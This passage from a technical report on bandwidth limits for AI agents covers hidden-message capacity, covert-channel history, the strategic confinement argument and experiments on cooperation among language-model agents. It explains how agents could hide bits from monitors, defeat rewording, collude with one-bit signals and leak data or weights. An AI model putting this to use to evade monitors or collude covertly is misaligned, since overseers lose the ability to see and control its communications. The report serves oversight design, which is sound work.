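- Normal messages never become fully predictable. At least one in every so many must have a probable alternative.

Language models easily meet the sampling condition because they write by sampling the next token. The last condition is the one a designer can keep from being met, for example by requiring a form with only one valid entry. But Hopper and colleagues' definition of a message also covers actions and pauses, so an agent limited to a fixed form may still be able to choose when to send it.

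The entropy bound depends on what the monitor knows. The software that runs a language model usually picks tokens with a pseudorandom generator, which computes random-looking numbers from a starting value called a seed. To a monitor without the seed, the text appears to have its full entropy. A monitor who has the seed and can rerun the model can predict nearly every token, so almost no other tokens would be acceptable. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues use this kind of check to detect the theft of a model's weights in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which a later section covers.

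### The square-root law

Matching normal traffic perfectly requires knowing its exact statistics. Nobody has an exact statistical description of photographs, so people who hide data in photographs have to accept small deviations and hope the monitor doesn't collect enough of them to detect the hidden data.

Suppose again that agents normally write "done" and "finished" equally often. A sender wrongly believes that "done" makes up 75% of normal reports and matches its altered messages to that figure. A choice with odds of 75 to 25 has an entropy of 0.81 bits, so each altered message can hide at most that much. When the sender alters 8% of its messages, the overall share of "done" rises to 52%. Halving the number it alters per hundred halves this deviation but cuts the divergence per message to a quarter, because for small deviations the divergence grows with their square. With four times as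 many messages, the sender can therefore alter twice as many in total at the same risk:

| Messages sent | Messages altered | Share of "done" | Total divergence (bits) | Hidden bits, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 52% | 0.115 | 6.5 |
| 400 | 16 | 51% | 0.115 | 13 |
| 1,600 | 32 | 50.5% | 0.115 | 26 |

In every row, a monitor that never raises a false alarm catches the sender at most 8% of the time. This is the square-root law. When matching is imperfect, *n* messages can safely hide on the order of √*n* bits. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) proves this for sources in which each element depends only on the one before, as long as the sender's changes are independent of each other. If the payload grows faster than this, according to *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), the monitor eventually catches the sender with near certainty.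 For example, a sender who kept altering 8% of messages would have written "done" about 200 times too often after 10,000 messages, which is four standard deviations.

Cutting traffic to a quarter therefore only halves the total number of bits colluders can hide. This is a poor tradeoff for a designer, since the agents lose three quarters of their messages.

Pooling the agents' records works better. If 16 agents send 100 messages each and each agent has a separate monitor, each can hide 6.5 bits at the risk shown in the table, so the group can hide 104 bits. A single monitor that examines all 1,600 messages together limits the group to 26 bits at the same risk, without requiring any agent to send less. Harmsen and Pearlman note that detectors typically judge each item separately rather than using the whole sequence.

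The square root law can't be used alone to calculate how many bits 1,000 messages will hide, because it leaves the scaling constant unknown (*Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia*, 2021). The exact form of the law also varies. When no noise disturbs the messages, the total hidden in *n* messages can be on the order of √*n* log *n*, according to *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016). Cutting 10,000 messages to 2,500 then leaves about 42% of the hidden bits, instead of the 50% that √*n* alone would give. The law also has empirical support. Vlasov's *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography* (2019) describes it as both an empirical observation and a set of theorems, though hiding and detection methods have both changed since the experiments of 2008.

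### Which case fits a language model?

With perfect matching, the number of bits a sender can hide grows in proportion to traffic. If each of 1,600 messages leaves one bit of free choice, the sender can hide up to 1,600 bits, while the imperfect sender in the table could hide only 26. Cutting the traffic to a quarter lowers the limit to 400 bits, which is still far more than 26.

*Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends taking the square-root law "with a pinch of salt", because models of hiding differ on what a realistic sender can do. How much a sender can hide depends largely on whether they have to alter an existing text or picture or can create a new one. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* cites a result that a sender who can write the cover text can exceed the law's limit and hide on the order of *n* bits.

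Agents that are language models normally communicate in text they generate themselves. Someone who runs the model can read off the exact probability of every possible next token, which nobody can do for a photograph. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compares six provably secure schemes for hiding messages in such text, four of which leave the model's distribution completely unchanged. Rinberg and colleagues write that schemes of this kind can hide almost as many bits as the entropy of the response. However, Yan and colleagues know of no scheme that leaves the distribution unchanged, recovers the message without errors and needs little computation.

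These results apply to software that controls how the model's tokens are chosen. A model acting on its own lacks that control, because it only produces probabilities and a separate sampler draws the token. To hide a message, it would have to shift its probabilities according to a secret while keeping them right on average. It may be bad at this, so for now it is probably an imperfect sender. A later section covers tests of what models manage to signal. It is safer for designers to assume perfect matching whenever an agent can run code that calls a language model, because the code can then do the sampling.

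The square-root law helps a monitor who knows what normal traffic looks like. If two agents have been signalling from the start, their past messages can't serve as a baseline, so the monitor needs a clean copy of the model and the context in which each message was written.

### What a length limit removes

The case for limiting bandwidth requires that a limit also lower hidden capacity. By the entropy bound, it does so only as far as it reduces the number of acceptable alternatives. Dividing a message's entropy into two parts shows where those alternatives are. If *F* is the factual content that anyone can read in the message *S*, then

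*H*(*S*) = *H*(*F*) + *H*(*S* | *F*)

Here *H*(*F*) is the uncertainty about what the agent will report, and *H*(*S* | *F*) is the freedom it has in how to word the report.

Suppose a bug report of 100 tokens has an entropy of 100 bits. Naming the faulty line among a million takes 20 of them, and the other 80 are choices of wording. A cap of 50 tokens might leave the 20 bits of content and 30 of wording. It might leave more, because an agent that has to be brief will drop the predictable words first, so each remaining token is likely to carry more information. Replacing the report with a single numeric field for the line number removes the 80 bits of wording and keeps the 20 bits of content. If the monitor can confirm that this is the only faulty line, the field has no hidden capacity.

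A restricted vocabulary or a fixed schema therefore meets the condition much better than a cap on length does. But some reports don't fit any field. An agent needs free text to explain why the line is faulty and how it found out, and free text again leaves room for hidden information.

### Rewording as noise

A monitor can also change messages before delivering them. Hopper and colleagues recount that wartime postal censors crossed out long strings of digits and sometimes deleted innocent-looking sentences at random. For AI agents, the natural equivalent is a separate model that rewords each message but keeps its meaning, which adds noise to any message the agents have hidden in it.

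If rewording flips each hidden bit with probability *p*, each can reliably carry at most 1 − *H*(*p*) bits of information, where *H*(*p*) is the entropy of the flip. This capacity falls to 0.53 bits at *p* = 10%, 0.19 at 25%, and zero at 50%. A rewording model that turned all four acceptable sentences into the same one would remove both bits hidden in the choice among them.

Rewording by current models doesn't go that far. Shportko (2026), in *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, had a language model hide three bits in each sentence of some short texts. Another instance recovered the right value for 95.7% of sentences before rewording and 54.8% after, compared with 12.5% by chance. Shportko estimates that rewording cut the capacity from about 39 bits per kilobyte of text to about 14. Models from one family did the hiding, reading and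 rewording, so other combinations may give different figures.

Shportko also offers a proof that hiding a message must make a text more complex, which would give monitors something to measure. But the proof assumes that a description of the meaning almost completely determines the text, which leaves hardly any choice of wording to carry the hidden bits. If texts with hidden messages have exactly the same distribution as normal texts, they are no more complex on average.

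Noise may do the most damage before the agents share a secret. *A square-root law for active wardens* (Li and Craver, 2011) studies hidden messages sent without a key, such as those two parties use to agree on one. The number of errors needed to destroy such a message grows no faster than the square root of the length of the surrounding text. Spreading the message over a longer text therefore makes it more fragile, because a smaller share of the text has to be corrupted. Agents that start with a shared secret can skip this exchange.

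Adding noise can sometimes weaken monitoring. Harmsen and Pearlman describe two detectors that together block every message, because each blocks what the other would pass. If a step between the detectors alters the messages, some can pass the first detector in their original form and the second in their altered form. A rewording model placed between two monitors could create the same kind of gap.

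Receivers can also ask the sender to clarify a reworded message. One wartime censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" Limiting the number of replies would make rewording more effective against hidden messages, but it would also restrict agents with honest questions.

Even thorough rewording preserves a message's meaning. In the bug report, it can disrupt the 80 bits of wording but not the 20 bits that identify the line. An agent that has found two faults and can report only one at a time can still send a hidden bit by choosing which to report first.

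## Why a few leaked bits can be enough to cause harm

Fixed forms and rewording can greatly reduce hidden capacity, but an agent that can still report anything usually keeps a bit or two of it. Whether that matters depends on how harm grows with the number of bits. Computer security specialists have faced this question since the 1970s because they could slow most leaks but seldom stop them.

### Lampson's bill

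*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The program might do its job properly and still leak the data to the program's owner. Wrong answers at least give the customer evidence for a complaint, but a leak generally leaves no sign. The confinement problem is how to prevent such leaks.

A service could leak information about a customer's data through the amount it bills, because the service's owner has to see a copy of the bill. Lampson thought that restricting the form of bills could reduce this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures. For instance, the customer could work out the bill from published prices, leaving the service only the right to refuse the job. Purchase orders work this way, but the customer has to be able to do the calculation.

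Other leaks are harder to close. A service can vary how heavily it loads the computer, and another program can detect the resulting changes in speed. Lampson used the term "covert channel" only for paths like this and classed the service's bill as a legitimate channel. Messages between AI agents are more like the bill, since they are meant to be delivered.

Forbidding the service to call any other program would stop the leaks, but Lampson dismissed this as impractical. Masking the load might mean slowing the service down or generating pointless disk activity, which could use a lot of computing resources. For customers willing to accept some leakage, he suggested limiting the capacity of the covert channels instead, which would use less.

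### How one bit per second became acceptable

The US Defense Department made this cheaper alternative part of its standards. Its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, first published in 1983 and revised in 1985, covered computers that hold data at several levels of secrecy for users with different clearances. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a chapter of the criteria, gives three rates:

| Rate of the covert channel | Guidance | Reason |
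|---|---|---|
| Over 100 bits per second | "High", and out of place in a secure system | Many computer terminals ran at about this speed |
| Under 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings | Slow channels are deeply ingrained in system designs, and reducing them could cost a great deal |
| Over 0.1 bits per second | The system should be able to audit use of the channel where possible | Auditing can reveal serious leaks without slowing the system |

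Even a slow leak can reveal valuable information. A channel that leaks one bit per second can transmit 86,400 bits a day, enough for about 1,800 words of plain text. It could leak a 128-bit encryption key in just over two minutes.

The Department conceded that reducing channels below a certain rate often degrades performance for legitimate users. The size of the slowdown depends on the method. A later guide in the same series, which the Federation of American Scientists hosts as *The Rainbow Books*, reports that making the clocks available to programs less precise slowed one VAX computer by only 5 to 6%. Delays that take effect only when a resource runs out have almost no effect on performance in normal use, because resources rarely run out.

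The cost can also be severe. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, analysed a database in which an update goes through only if every user's copy accepts it. Random refusals would drown out a hidden signal, but they would also block honest updates. With 15 users, the formulas for this case give:

| Chance that each user refuses at random | Capacity of the covert channel (bits per attempt) | Average attempts per honest update |
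|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.33 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 4.9 |
| 20% | 0.03 | 28 |

At a refusal rate of 10%, the leak is 85% smaller, but honest updates go through 79% more slowly. This does little for a designer who wants to remove most of the harm while keeping most of the useful work.

*A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993), from the government's own National Computer Security Center, concedes that no specific policy justified the thresholds of 1 and 0.1 bits per second. It argues that the right limit depends on what the system is for. In its example, a system holds 10,000 classified satellite images of about two million bits each, and a channel leaks 10,000 bits per second. The Center considered this threat negligible because the channel would leak only about 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection, and an audit would probably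 catch anyone who used it for that long.

Now suppose the system generates 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for eight hours. At 0.1 bits per second, a key leaks in less than 11 minutes. The Center suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second, so that a key would expire before all of it leaked. The tolerable rates in these two examples differ by a factor of five million.

### Why capacity misjudges short messages

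Channel capacity is a long-run average, so it can be a poor guide to what happens early on. Moskowitz and Kang imagine a channel whose first bit takes one tick of a clock, the second two ticks, the third four, and so on. Sending *n* bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate is

*n* / (2ⁿ − 1)

The rate approaches zero as *n* grows, so the capacity is zero. Yet the first four bits arrive without error in 15 ticks. Another example channel carries 100 bits in the first tick and only noise afterwards, and its capacity is also zero. Two AI agents that talk freely before their monitor starts would be in a similar position, and 100 bits might be enough for them to agree on a plan.

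Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed a small message criterion, to use alongside capacity. It specifies how much leakage is acceptable by the length of the message in bits, the time it takes to arrive and how accurately it gets through. They did not propose general values for these quantities. For a sealed-bid auction that closes in an hour, a designer might rule out any channel that could deliver one bit within the hour with 75% accuracy.

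Capacity can also make a short leak look faster than it is. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* (Proctor and Neumann, 1992) describes a channel that answers a yes-or-no question roughly once every 17 minutes and is right three times in four. Its capacity is 0.19 bits per use, which suggests one bit takes about an hour and a half. But capacity assumes long messages with elaborate error correction. Someone who wants a single answer has to receive it repeatedly and go with the majority, which takes around five hours to reach 99% confidence.

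The answer gets out either way, and Proctor and Neumann objected to the practice of slowing channels down. They wanted designers to remove the channels by giving each level of secrecy its own processors, even if that was less efficient. They accepted slow channels only in special situations, such as when a secret expires before it can leak. A sealed bid is such a secret, because nobody can exploit it after the bidding closes. Holding agents' messages until then would protect the auction just as well as blocking them, if the agents' honest work could also wait.

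### The strategic confinement argument

In June 2026, Schroeder de Witt revisited Lampson's example of the bill and asked what changes if the service and its owner are agents that can reason about each other. The argument has five steps.

1. The customer can't remove the channel. A complicated proprietary program produces the bill, and she can check only that the amount looks plausible. The most she can establish is an upper limit on the leak, which is the capacity of one bill times the number of bills.
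2. The service and its owner are strategic. Each works out what the other is likely to do and how the other will interpret a signal.
3. They share knowledge of the world, including which facts about a customer would damage her most. They can therefore settle on the same question without discussing it, just as Susan and Roberto could both head for the station.
4. Some damaging facts take very few bits to state. Schroeder de Witt's examples include whether someone is likely to default on a loan and whether they have a particular diagnosis. A fact of this kind is a high-impact predicate.
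5. Both sides already know the question, so the bill has to carry only the answer. If the answer is yes or no, one bit is enough.

A limit on the number of leaked bits doesn't necessarily limit the harm, because a small signal can be enough to select one of several joint plans, much as it does in Aumann's correlated equilibrium.

The harm from a small leak can depend heavily on how the sender chooses what to leak. Suppose a customer's record consists of 1,000 yes-or-no facts, and leaking all of them would do 100 units of harm. One fact accounts for 90 units, and the other 999 share the remaining 10. The designer limits the leak to one bit. A faulty program that leaks a fact at random does 0.1 units of harm on average, while a strategic agent that picks the worst fact does 90. Against the strategic agent, the limit blocks 99.9% of the bits but prevents only 10% of the harm. If the harm were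 spread evenly over all 1,000 facts, either sender would do 0.1 units, and the limit would prevent 99.9% of the harm.

Security researchers already had ways to weigh a leak by its value to an attacker. Schroeder de Witt adds that the agents themselves choose which fact to send, using shared knowledge that an overseer may not have. He also predicts that the problem will grow as agents improve. Better planning helps a sender decide what to leak, whereas a better monitor mainly gets better at reading messages and reducing capacity, which may not reduce the worst harm. This is plausible, but the note has no measurements of which side gains more.

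### When a limit on bits does limit harm

According to Schroeder de Witt, an argument from limited capacity to limited harm needs at least one of these conditions:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The agents don't share enough knowledge to settle on the same harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

The first two conditions are hard to guarantee for language-model agents. Developers build agents to plan and to anticipate others, so the first condition becomes less likely to hold as agents improve. Agents that run on the same model, or on models trained on similar text, share a lot of knowledge. Schroeder de Witt suggests that designers may need to govern what agents know in common as well as what they can access, but concedes that it is unclear what tools could do this.

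A bandwidth limit can meet only the third condition, which is stricter than it may look. A diagnosis that applies to one person in 100 has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the limit would have to be lower still. Even a limit below the entropy can be unsafe. If the two answers are equally likely, half a bit of information can let the receiver guess correctly up to 89% of the time, and a tenth of a bit up to 68%. Schroeder de Witt therefore writes in the note that the channel must carry almost no information about the fact.

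In some narrow tasks, agents can limit leakage without making their messages less useful to the receiver. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta et al., 2026) found that a fixed message form preserved every decision the receiver made and held leakage of a one-bit fact to about 0.03 bits. This bound covers a single message, so keeping a fact secret for months would require a limit on the total leaked over that time. It also doesn't apply to receivers that need free text.

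### Copying a database and signalling a bid

Suppose one agent tries to copy a one-gigabyte customer database (eight billion bits) to an outside partner, and another tries to tell its partner whether it will bid for a contract. The table shows the fewest messages each would need at three levels of hidden capacity. The levels come from the examples of free text, an eight-entry form and Pandey and colleagues' fixed form.

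| Hidden capacity per message | Messages to copy the database | Messages to signal the bid |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 80 million | 1 |
| 3 bits | 2.7 billion | 1 |
| 0.03 bits | 267 billion | 34 |

Any of these limits makes copying the database impractical, and each further cut slows copying in proportion. The limits on outgoing data that protect a model's weights rely on the same arithmetic, as a later section explains. Cutting capacity from 100 bits to 3 makes no difference to the bid signal. Only the last limit affects it, and the agent can still get the signal through if it sends enough messages before the auction closes.

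The harm from one leaked bit about a bid depends on the size of the contract. Suppose two firms could each do a job for $6 million, and the buyer would pay up to $10 million. Competition would push the price close to $6 million. If one firm learns that the other won't bid, which takes only one bit, it can ask for nearly $10 million, costing the buyer almost $4 million more. On a contract ten times as large, the same bit would cost the buyer almost $40 million.

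### How many harms fit into one bit?

Schroeder de Witt gives examples of one-bit harms but no figures on how common they are. Many harms require far more data, such as stealing a design or publishing thousands of private letters, and a bandwidth limit protects against those.

One bit can be enough to harm one person, but harming many people may take many bits. An agent that leaks one yes-or-no fact about each of a million patients has to send up to a million bits. A channel of one bit per second could expose 86,400 patients a day, while one of 0.002 bits per second could expose about 173. The slower channel protects most patients, although it can still leak the fact about the first one.

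The one-bit figure also assumes that both agents know whose record they are discussing. In the bill example they do, because the bill belongs to a particular customer. If they didn't, picking out one patient in a million would take another 20 bits.

The sender may also need bits to indicate which question it is answering. If 1,000 yes-or-no facts about the customer seem equally worth leaking, it needs about ten bits to identify one and another bit to give the answer. A five-bit limit would prevent this unless both agents already saw the same fact as the obvious one to leak, in which case the sender would need only the bit for the answer.

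The evidence that language models treat the same things as obvious is indirect. Schroeder de Witt cites several studies in which models converged on the same choice in coordination games, and preliminary work suggesting that whether agents agree on compatible schemes depends on shared materials, repeated contact and common knowledge. This supports the third step of the argument, but choosing the same option in a game is easier than picking the same damaging fact out of a confidential file, especially when the sender can see the file and the receiver can't.

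### Rivals need a reason to believe the signal

The service in Schroeder de Witt's argument aims to tell its owner the truth, but rival bidders don't share the goal of informing each other. Suppose one of the two firms announces that it won't bid, and the other believes it and asks for $10 million. The first firm can then bid $9 million, win the contract and make $3 million. A firm that plans to bid therefore has a reason to say it won't. Its rival has no reason to believe the message and learns nothing from it, even though the channel delivers the bit. In Farrell and Rabin's terms, the message is neither self-committing nor self-signaling.

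The signal becomes believable if the same company controls both agents, if the agents share a goal, or if the firms expect to deal with each other again and can punish a lie. The strategic confinement argument is therefore strongest for copies of one model with a shared goal. For agents with opposing interests, it shows what they could do with one bit if they trusted each other, and a designer may be able to prevent that trust. Schroeder de Witt also expects incentives to be a more efficient remedy than cutting capacity further.

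### Does repeated collusion need a steady supply of bits?

A leaked diagnosis does its damage once, but firms that rig bids usually want to do it again. Whether they need more messages to do so depends on what changes between rounds. Sellers that can see each other's prices and bidders that take turns by the calendar need no further messages, so a limit on communication can't stop them once the arrangement is in place. But the cartel that Awaya and Krishna describe needs new sales reports from its members every round.

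Bidders may need to send new bits for each auction too. Suppose two firms want each contract to go to whichever has idle staff that month, and only one of them knows which firm that is. The firm that knows has to send one bit per auction, so only a limit below one bit per auction would interfere with the scheme.

A limit of one bit per ten auctions would let the firms coordinate fully on only a tenth of them, but contract sizes are often public, so the firms could use their bits on the largest. If the largest tenth of the contracts accounted for 70% of the money, the limit would remove only about 30% of the harm, compared with about 90% if all the contracts were the same size.

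## Experiments on message size and useful cooperation between language-model agents

The bit counts so far come from theory, which assumes that agents send the right information and make full use of what they receive, but language models often do neither. Experiments can show how much bandwidth they need in practice by varying the length, form or timing of what they exchange, or which agents send to which. Each experiment measures part of *U*(*B*), the curve for useful performance.

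### What one word can do

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had four language models play a Stag Hunt. If all four hunted the stag, each got 10 points. Otherwise, the hare hunters got 3 points each and the stag hunters got nothing. Hunting the stag was therefore worth the risk only if the other three players were at least 30% likely to do the same. In some games, each player could broadcast one word before choosing.

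| Group | Cooperation without messages | Cooperation with one word each |
|---|---|---|
| Four models from different families | 0% | 96.7% |
| Two pairs, each from one family | 52.2% | 100% |

"Stag" made up 73% of messages in the rounds where players cooperated. "Together" and "cooperate" worked less well, apparently because they don't name an action. One-word messages are close to the theoretical minimum of one bit per player.

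The related pairs reached 52.2% without any messages. Madmoun and Lahlou suggest that models from the same family share tendencies that help them coordinate, much as the focal-point argument predicts. Limiting bandwidth cannot affect that part of their coordination, whether useful or harmful.

More cooperation does not always leave a group better off. Madmoun and Lahlou also ran a ten-round public goods game. In each round, four players each get 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits it equally, so each token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to every player, including the contributor. Players can then spend tokens to punish each other, and each token spent takes three from the target.

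With one-word messages, contributions rose from 48% to 71% of the tokens, but the average payoff fell from 184.4 to 127.5. Before punishment, ten rounds at 48% would have given each player about 258 tokens, and ten rounds at 71% about 285. Punishment must therefore have reduced the average payoff by about 73 tokens without messages and 158 with them. Madmoun and Lahlou report that agents who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. Each token spent on punishment destroys four in total, including itself, so the extra punishment destroyed several times what players gained by contributing more.

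When the multiplier was 4, players got back the full value of each token they contributed, so nobody could gain by holding back. With messages, contributions rose from 55% to 100%. The contribution rate is more reliable than the reported payoff of 480 tokens, which doesn't match the 800 tokens before punishment that the game's formula gives. Messages seem to have helped most where the players had little reason to cheat.

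### Speakers who lie and agents who know they can't hear everyone

In the Stag Hunt, the players generally did what they said. El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, replaced one of the four players with an agent that always said "stag" and then hunted a hare. Group cooperation fell from 77% to 0%, which was inevitable because catching the stag takes all four players. The drop in the honest agents' earnings is more informative. Their average payoff fell from 8.0 points a round to 1.5, although they could have earned 3 by ignoring the messages and hunting hares.

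The honest agents were slow to learn. They chose "stag" 98% of the time in the first round. That fell to 43% in the second round, after the lie had come to light, but was still 38% in the fifth and last. Models from the Mixtral and DeepSeek families mostly gave up on the stag for good, while those from the Qwen and Llama families kept trying. The agents that kept trying averaged 0.45 points a round, and the more cautious ones averaged 2.42. GPT-4o was cautious in groups of four but more persistent in groups of five and six, so the difference isn't purely a fixed trait of each model. Limiting messages to one word clearly does not protect agents from a dishonest partner, who can still lie in one word.

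El Mir and colleagues also limited whose words each agent could see, this time with no liar in the group. In a ring, each agent saw the words of its two neighbours. In a star, a central agent saw every word and the others saw only the central agent's. Only some groups knew about the restriction.

| Who saw the words | Group cooperation when agents knew | Group cooperation when they didn't |
|---|---|---|
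| Everyone saw everyone's | 70% | 100% |
| Ring | 5% | 100% |
| Star | 0% | 80% |

The same missing words did much more damage when agents knew about the restriction than when they didn't. El Mir and colleagues conjecture that agents who know about it start to worry about players they can't hear. The comparison is confounded, because the prompt that didn't mention the restriction also left out the number of players. Even when every agent saw every word, the rate was 70% with the fuller prompt and 100% with the other. But the drop from 70% to 5% occurred among agents who all knew the rules, and each agent in the ring was missing only one word out of three. A limit on links can evidently do more harm through how agents interpret it than through the information it removes.

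### Steadier play, and what delay does

Messages can help even when they don't determine the next move. In repeated games run by Lorè and colleagues, a one-sentence message before each round made play steadier in 71 of 96 combinations of model, game and story, and less steady in five. Scores also rose by 0.4 to 1.0 points per agent per round, in games with a maximum payoff of 5. Most of the change came from Qwen and Granite, the models that had switched actions most when they couldn't talk. Falcon's play in the Stag Hunt hardly changed, so measuring the benefit of messages on Qwen would greatly overestimate it for Falcon.

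A limit can also delay information instead of shortening it. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026), pairs of agents played a 60-second prisoner's dilemma. Each agent could switch between cooperating and defecting every second, but a switch took effect and became visible to the other agent only after a delay of up to 20 seconds. The agents exchanged no messages, so the delay applied only to their moves.

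Mutual cooperation traced a U-shape. It was highest with no delay, dropped sharply at 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20. Nishimoto and colleagues explain the shape by two effects that pull in opposite directions:

- Delay makes cheating pay. With no delay, the other agent retaliates at once. With a delay of five seconds, a cheat profits until the retaliation arrives. One agent took the lack of a response as a sign of patience, and defected.
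- Delay also slows down feuds. These agents mostly copied each other's last move, so one defection could set off a long exchange of retaliation. When each reply took 15 or 20 seconds, fewer such exchanges got going.

A simple simulation with both effects reproduced the U-shaped relationship between delay and cooperation. The recovery at long delays may be partly due to the length of the game. At a delay of 20 seconds, a defection and the reply to it take 40 seconds, which leaves little time for repeated retaliation in a one-minute game. Nishimoto and colleagues tested two models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, ten times at each delay, and gave all the agents the same highly agreeable personality. The worrying result for a designer is that a delay of a few seconds did more harm than one of 20. Sellers who hold prices up by threatening retaliation would face the same temptation to cheat, so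 delay might also weaken a cartel, but in this game cooperation could not harm anyone outside the pair.

### When each agent holds one piece of the answer

In most of these games, an agent only has to communicate an intention. Real teams also have to share facts. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) built tasks from contracts, tax cases, company filings, medical papers and software. For each task, it identified a minimal set of facts that together settle the answer, but only if none is missing. It then compared one agent that held all the facts with a team in which each agent held one.

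Across eight models and 12 collections of documents, splitting the facts among agents lowered the success rate by 22.9 percentage points on average. The team holds the same facts either way, so this loss comes from having to communicate. Success fell by another 19.9 points when agents had to find their facts in the original documents.

Park and colleagues varied the message budget for one model, GPT-5.5, on 53 legal tasks of this harder kind. With 32 tokens per message, or roughly 25 English words, teams succeeded 55.3% of the time. With 128 tokens they reached 78.6%, and 256 tokens brought no further gain. The budget for private notes made less difference. The case for limiting bandwidth depends on teams performing close to their best under a modest cap, as they did here. But the cap can't be too low, since the success rate was about 23 percentage points lower at 32 tokens than at 128. With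 only 53 tasks, a gain of a few points beyond 128 tokens could have gone unnoticed.

Some messages made the team less likely to succeed. In 44 tax tasks, Park and colleagues gave one agent all but one of the necessary facts, which left some teammates with none. When those teammates had documents to read, they found things to say, and the team succeeded 21.2% of the time. When Park and colleagues deleted those teammates' messages and had the model make the final decision again from what remained, success rose to 68.9%. Deleting the messages made no significant difference when the same teammates had no documents. A rule that silenced the right agents would have produced the 47.7-point gain here, but Park and colleagues knew which agents had nothing to add because they had distributed the facts themselves.

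How agents ask for information also affects how well they cooperate. In some teams, a coordinator chose which agent would speak and asked it a question. In others, the agents took turns and answered the whole problem. On the finance tasks, taking turns worked better by 17.8 points when each agent held one fact, and by 31.4 when one agent held nearly all of them. The channel had enough capacity, but the coordinator's questions were often too narrow to draw several facts out of one agent. When Park and colleagues replaced the question with a plain invitation to contribute, the extra loss from having nearly all the facts in one agent disappeared.

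Part of the 22.9-point gap may therefore reflect a lack of practice more than limited bandwidth. Park and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, by rewarding only the quality of the team's final decision. Its score rose from 21.9% to 41.1% on one set of finance tasks, and from 33.5% to 41.1% on another that used larger teams than it had trained in. After training, agents participated more evenly, and in most tasks every agent spoke. Better-trained teams might work well with a tighter cap on message size, or might find uses for a looser one.

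### Recommendations, probabilities and the three-bit example

An agent with little bandwidth could simply say what it thinks the team should do. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, show why this can fail even when every agent reasons perfectly. Alice and Bob have to choose action 0 or action 1. Chance draws three values, *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Alice sees *b*₁ and *b*₃, and Bob sees *b*₂. The probability that action 1 is right is

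*p* = 0.5 + 0.20 *b*₁ + 0.15 *b*₁*b*₂ + 0.10 *b*₁*b*₂*b*₃

Suppose *b*₁ = +1, *b*₂ = −1 and *b*₃ = +1. Then *p* = 0.5 + 0.20 − 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.45, so action 0 is slightly better. Alice and Bob speak in turn, and the table shows what each says under two rules.

| Speaker | If they share probabilities | If they share only recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.70 | Action 1 |
| Bob | 0.55 | Action 1 |
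| Alice | 0.45 | Action 1 |

Alice starts at 0.70 because the terms that involve Bob's value average out to zero for her. Bob can tell from 0.70 that *b*₁ is +1. He subtracts 0.15 for his own value and says 0.55. Alice can tell from this that *b*₂ is −1, and she arrives at 0.45, the correct figure.

When they share only recommendations, Bob again works out *b*₁ and gets 0.55, which is above one half, so he recommends action 1. If *b*₂ had been +1, he would have got 0.85 and made the same recommendation. Alice therefore learns nothing about *b*₂, and every later recommendation depends only on *b*₁. The pair chooses the worse action whenever *b*₂ is −1 and *b*₃ is +1, which is a quarter of the time.

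The recommended action differs from the best one a quarter of the time, but only in close calls, so the loss is small. Averaged over all cases, the recommended action is right 70% of the time and the best action 72.5%. Alice lacks only *b*₂, which Bob could send in one bit. His recommendation also takes one bit but tells her nothing new. A rule about what messages must contain can therefore keep agents from sharing useful information even when the channel has enough bandwidth for it.

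Shi and colleagues prove a general version for longer chains of values, then test the idea on mazes. Two agents each see half the squares of a six-by-six maze and must agree on every move from one corner to the other. Small networks trained on mazes did better when they exchanged probabilities than when they exchanged moves, and improved with each round of communication.

Shi and colleagues asked four off-the-shelf GPT models to state a probability for each move, and for three of them this worked no better than naming a move. The stated probabilities were poorly calibrated (a calibrated agent is right in 70% of the cases where it says 70%). They then used 100 practice mazes to learn how to correct each model's probabilities before passing them on. After four rounds, each model's average success rate was at least twice as high with the corrected probabilities as with the raw ones.

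Some of that gain is specific to these mazes. The correct move was down or right 97% of the time, so a correction can help just by discounting "up" and "left". A crude rule that did only this worked about as well as the full correction for GPT-5.4-nano, but slightly worse for GPT-5.

Agents did worst when their messages were unrestricted. Shi and colleagues tested this with two models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano. Both solved almost no mazes when they received their partner's full response, including its reasoning, though GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% when it could see the whole maze. The scoring magnifies differences because one wrong move fails the maze and the shortest route takes ten moves. An agent that gets 90% of its moves right would complete such a route only about 35% of the time. Even so, both models did better when they received a few numbers than when they received their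 partner's full reasoning.

### Two budget curves that point in opposite directions

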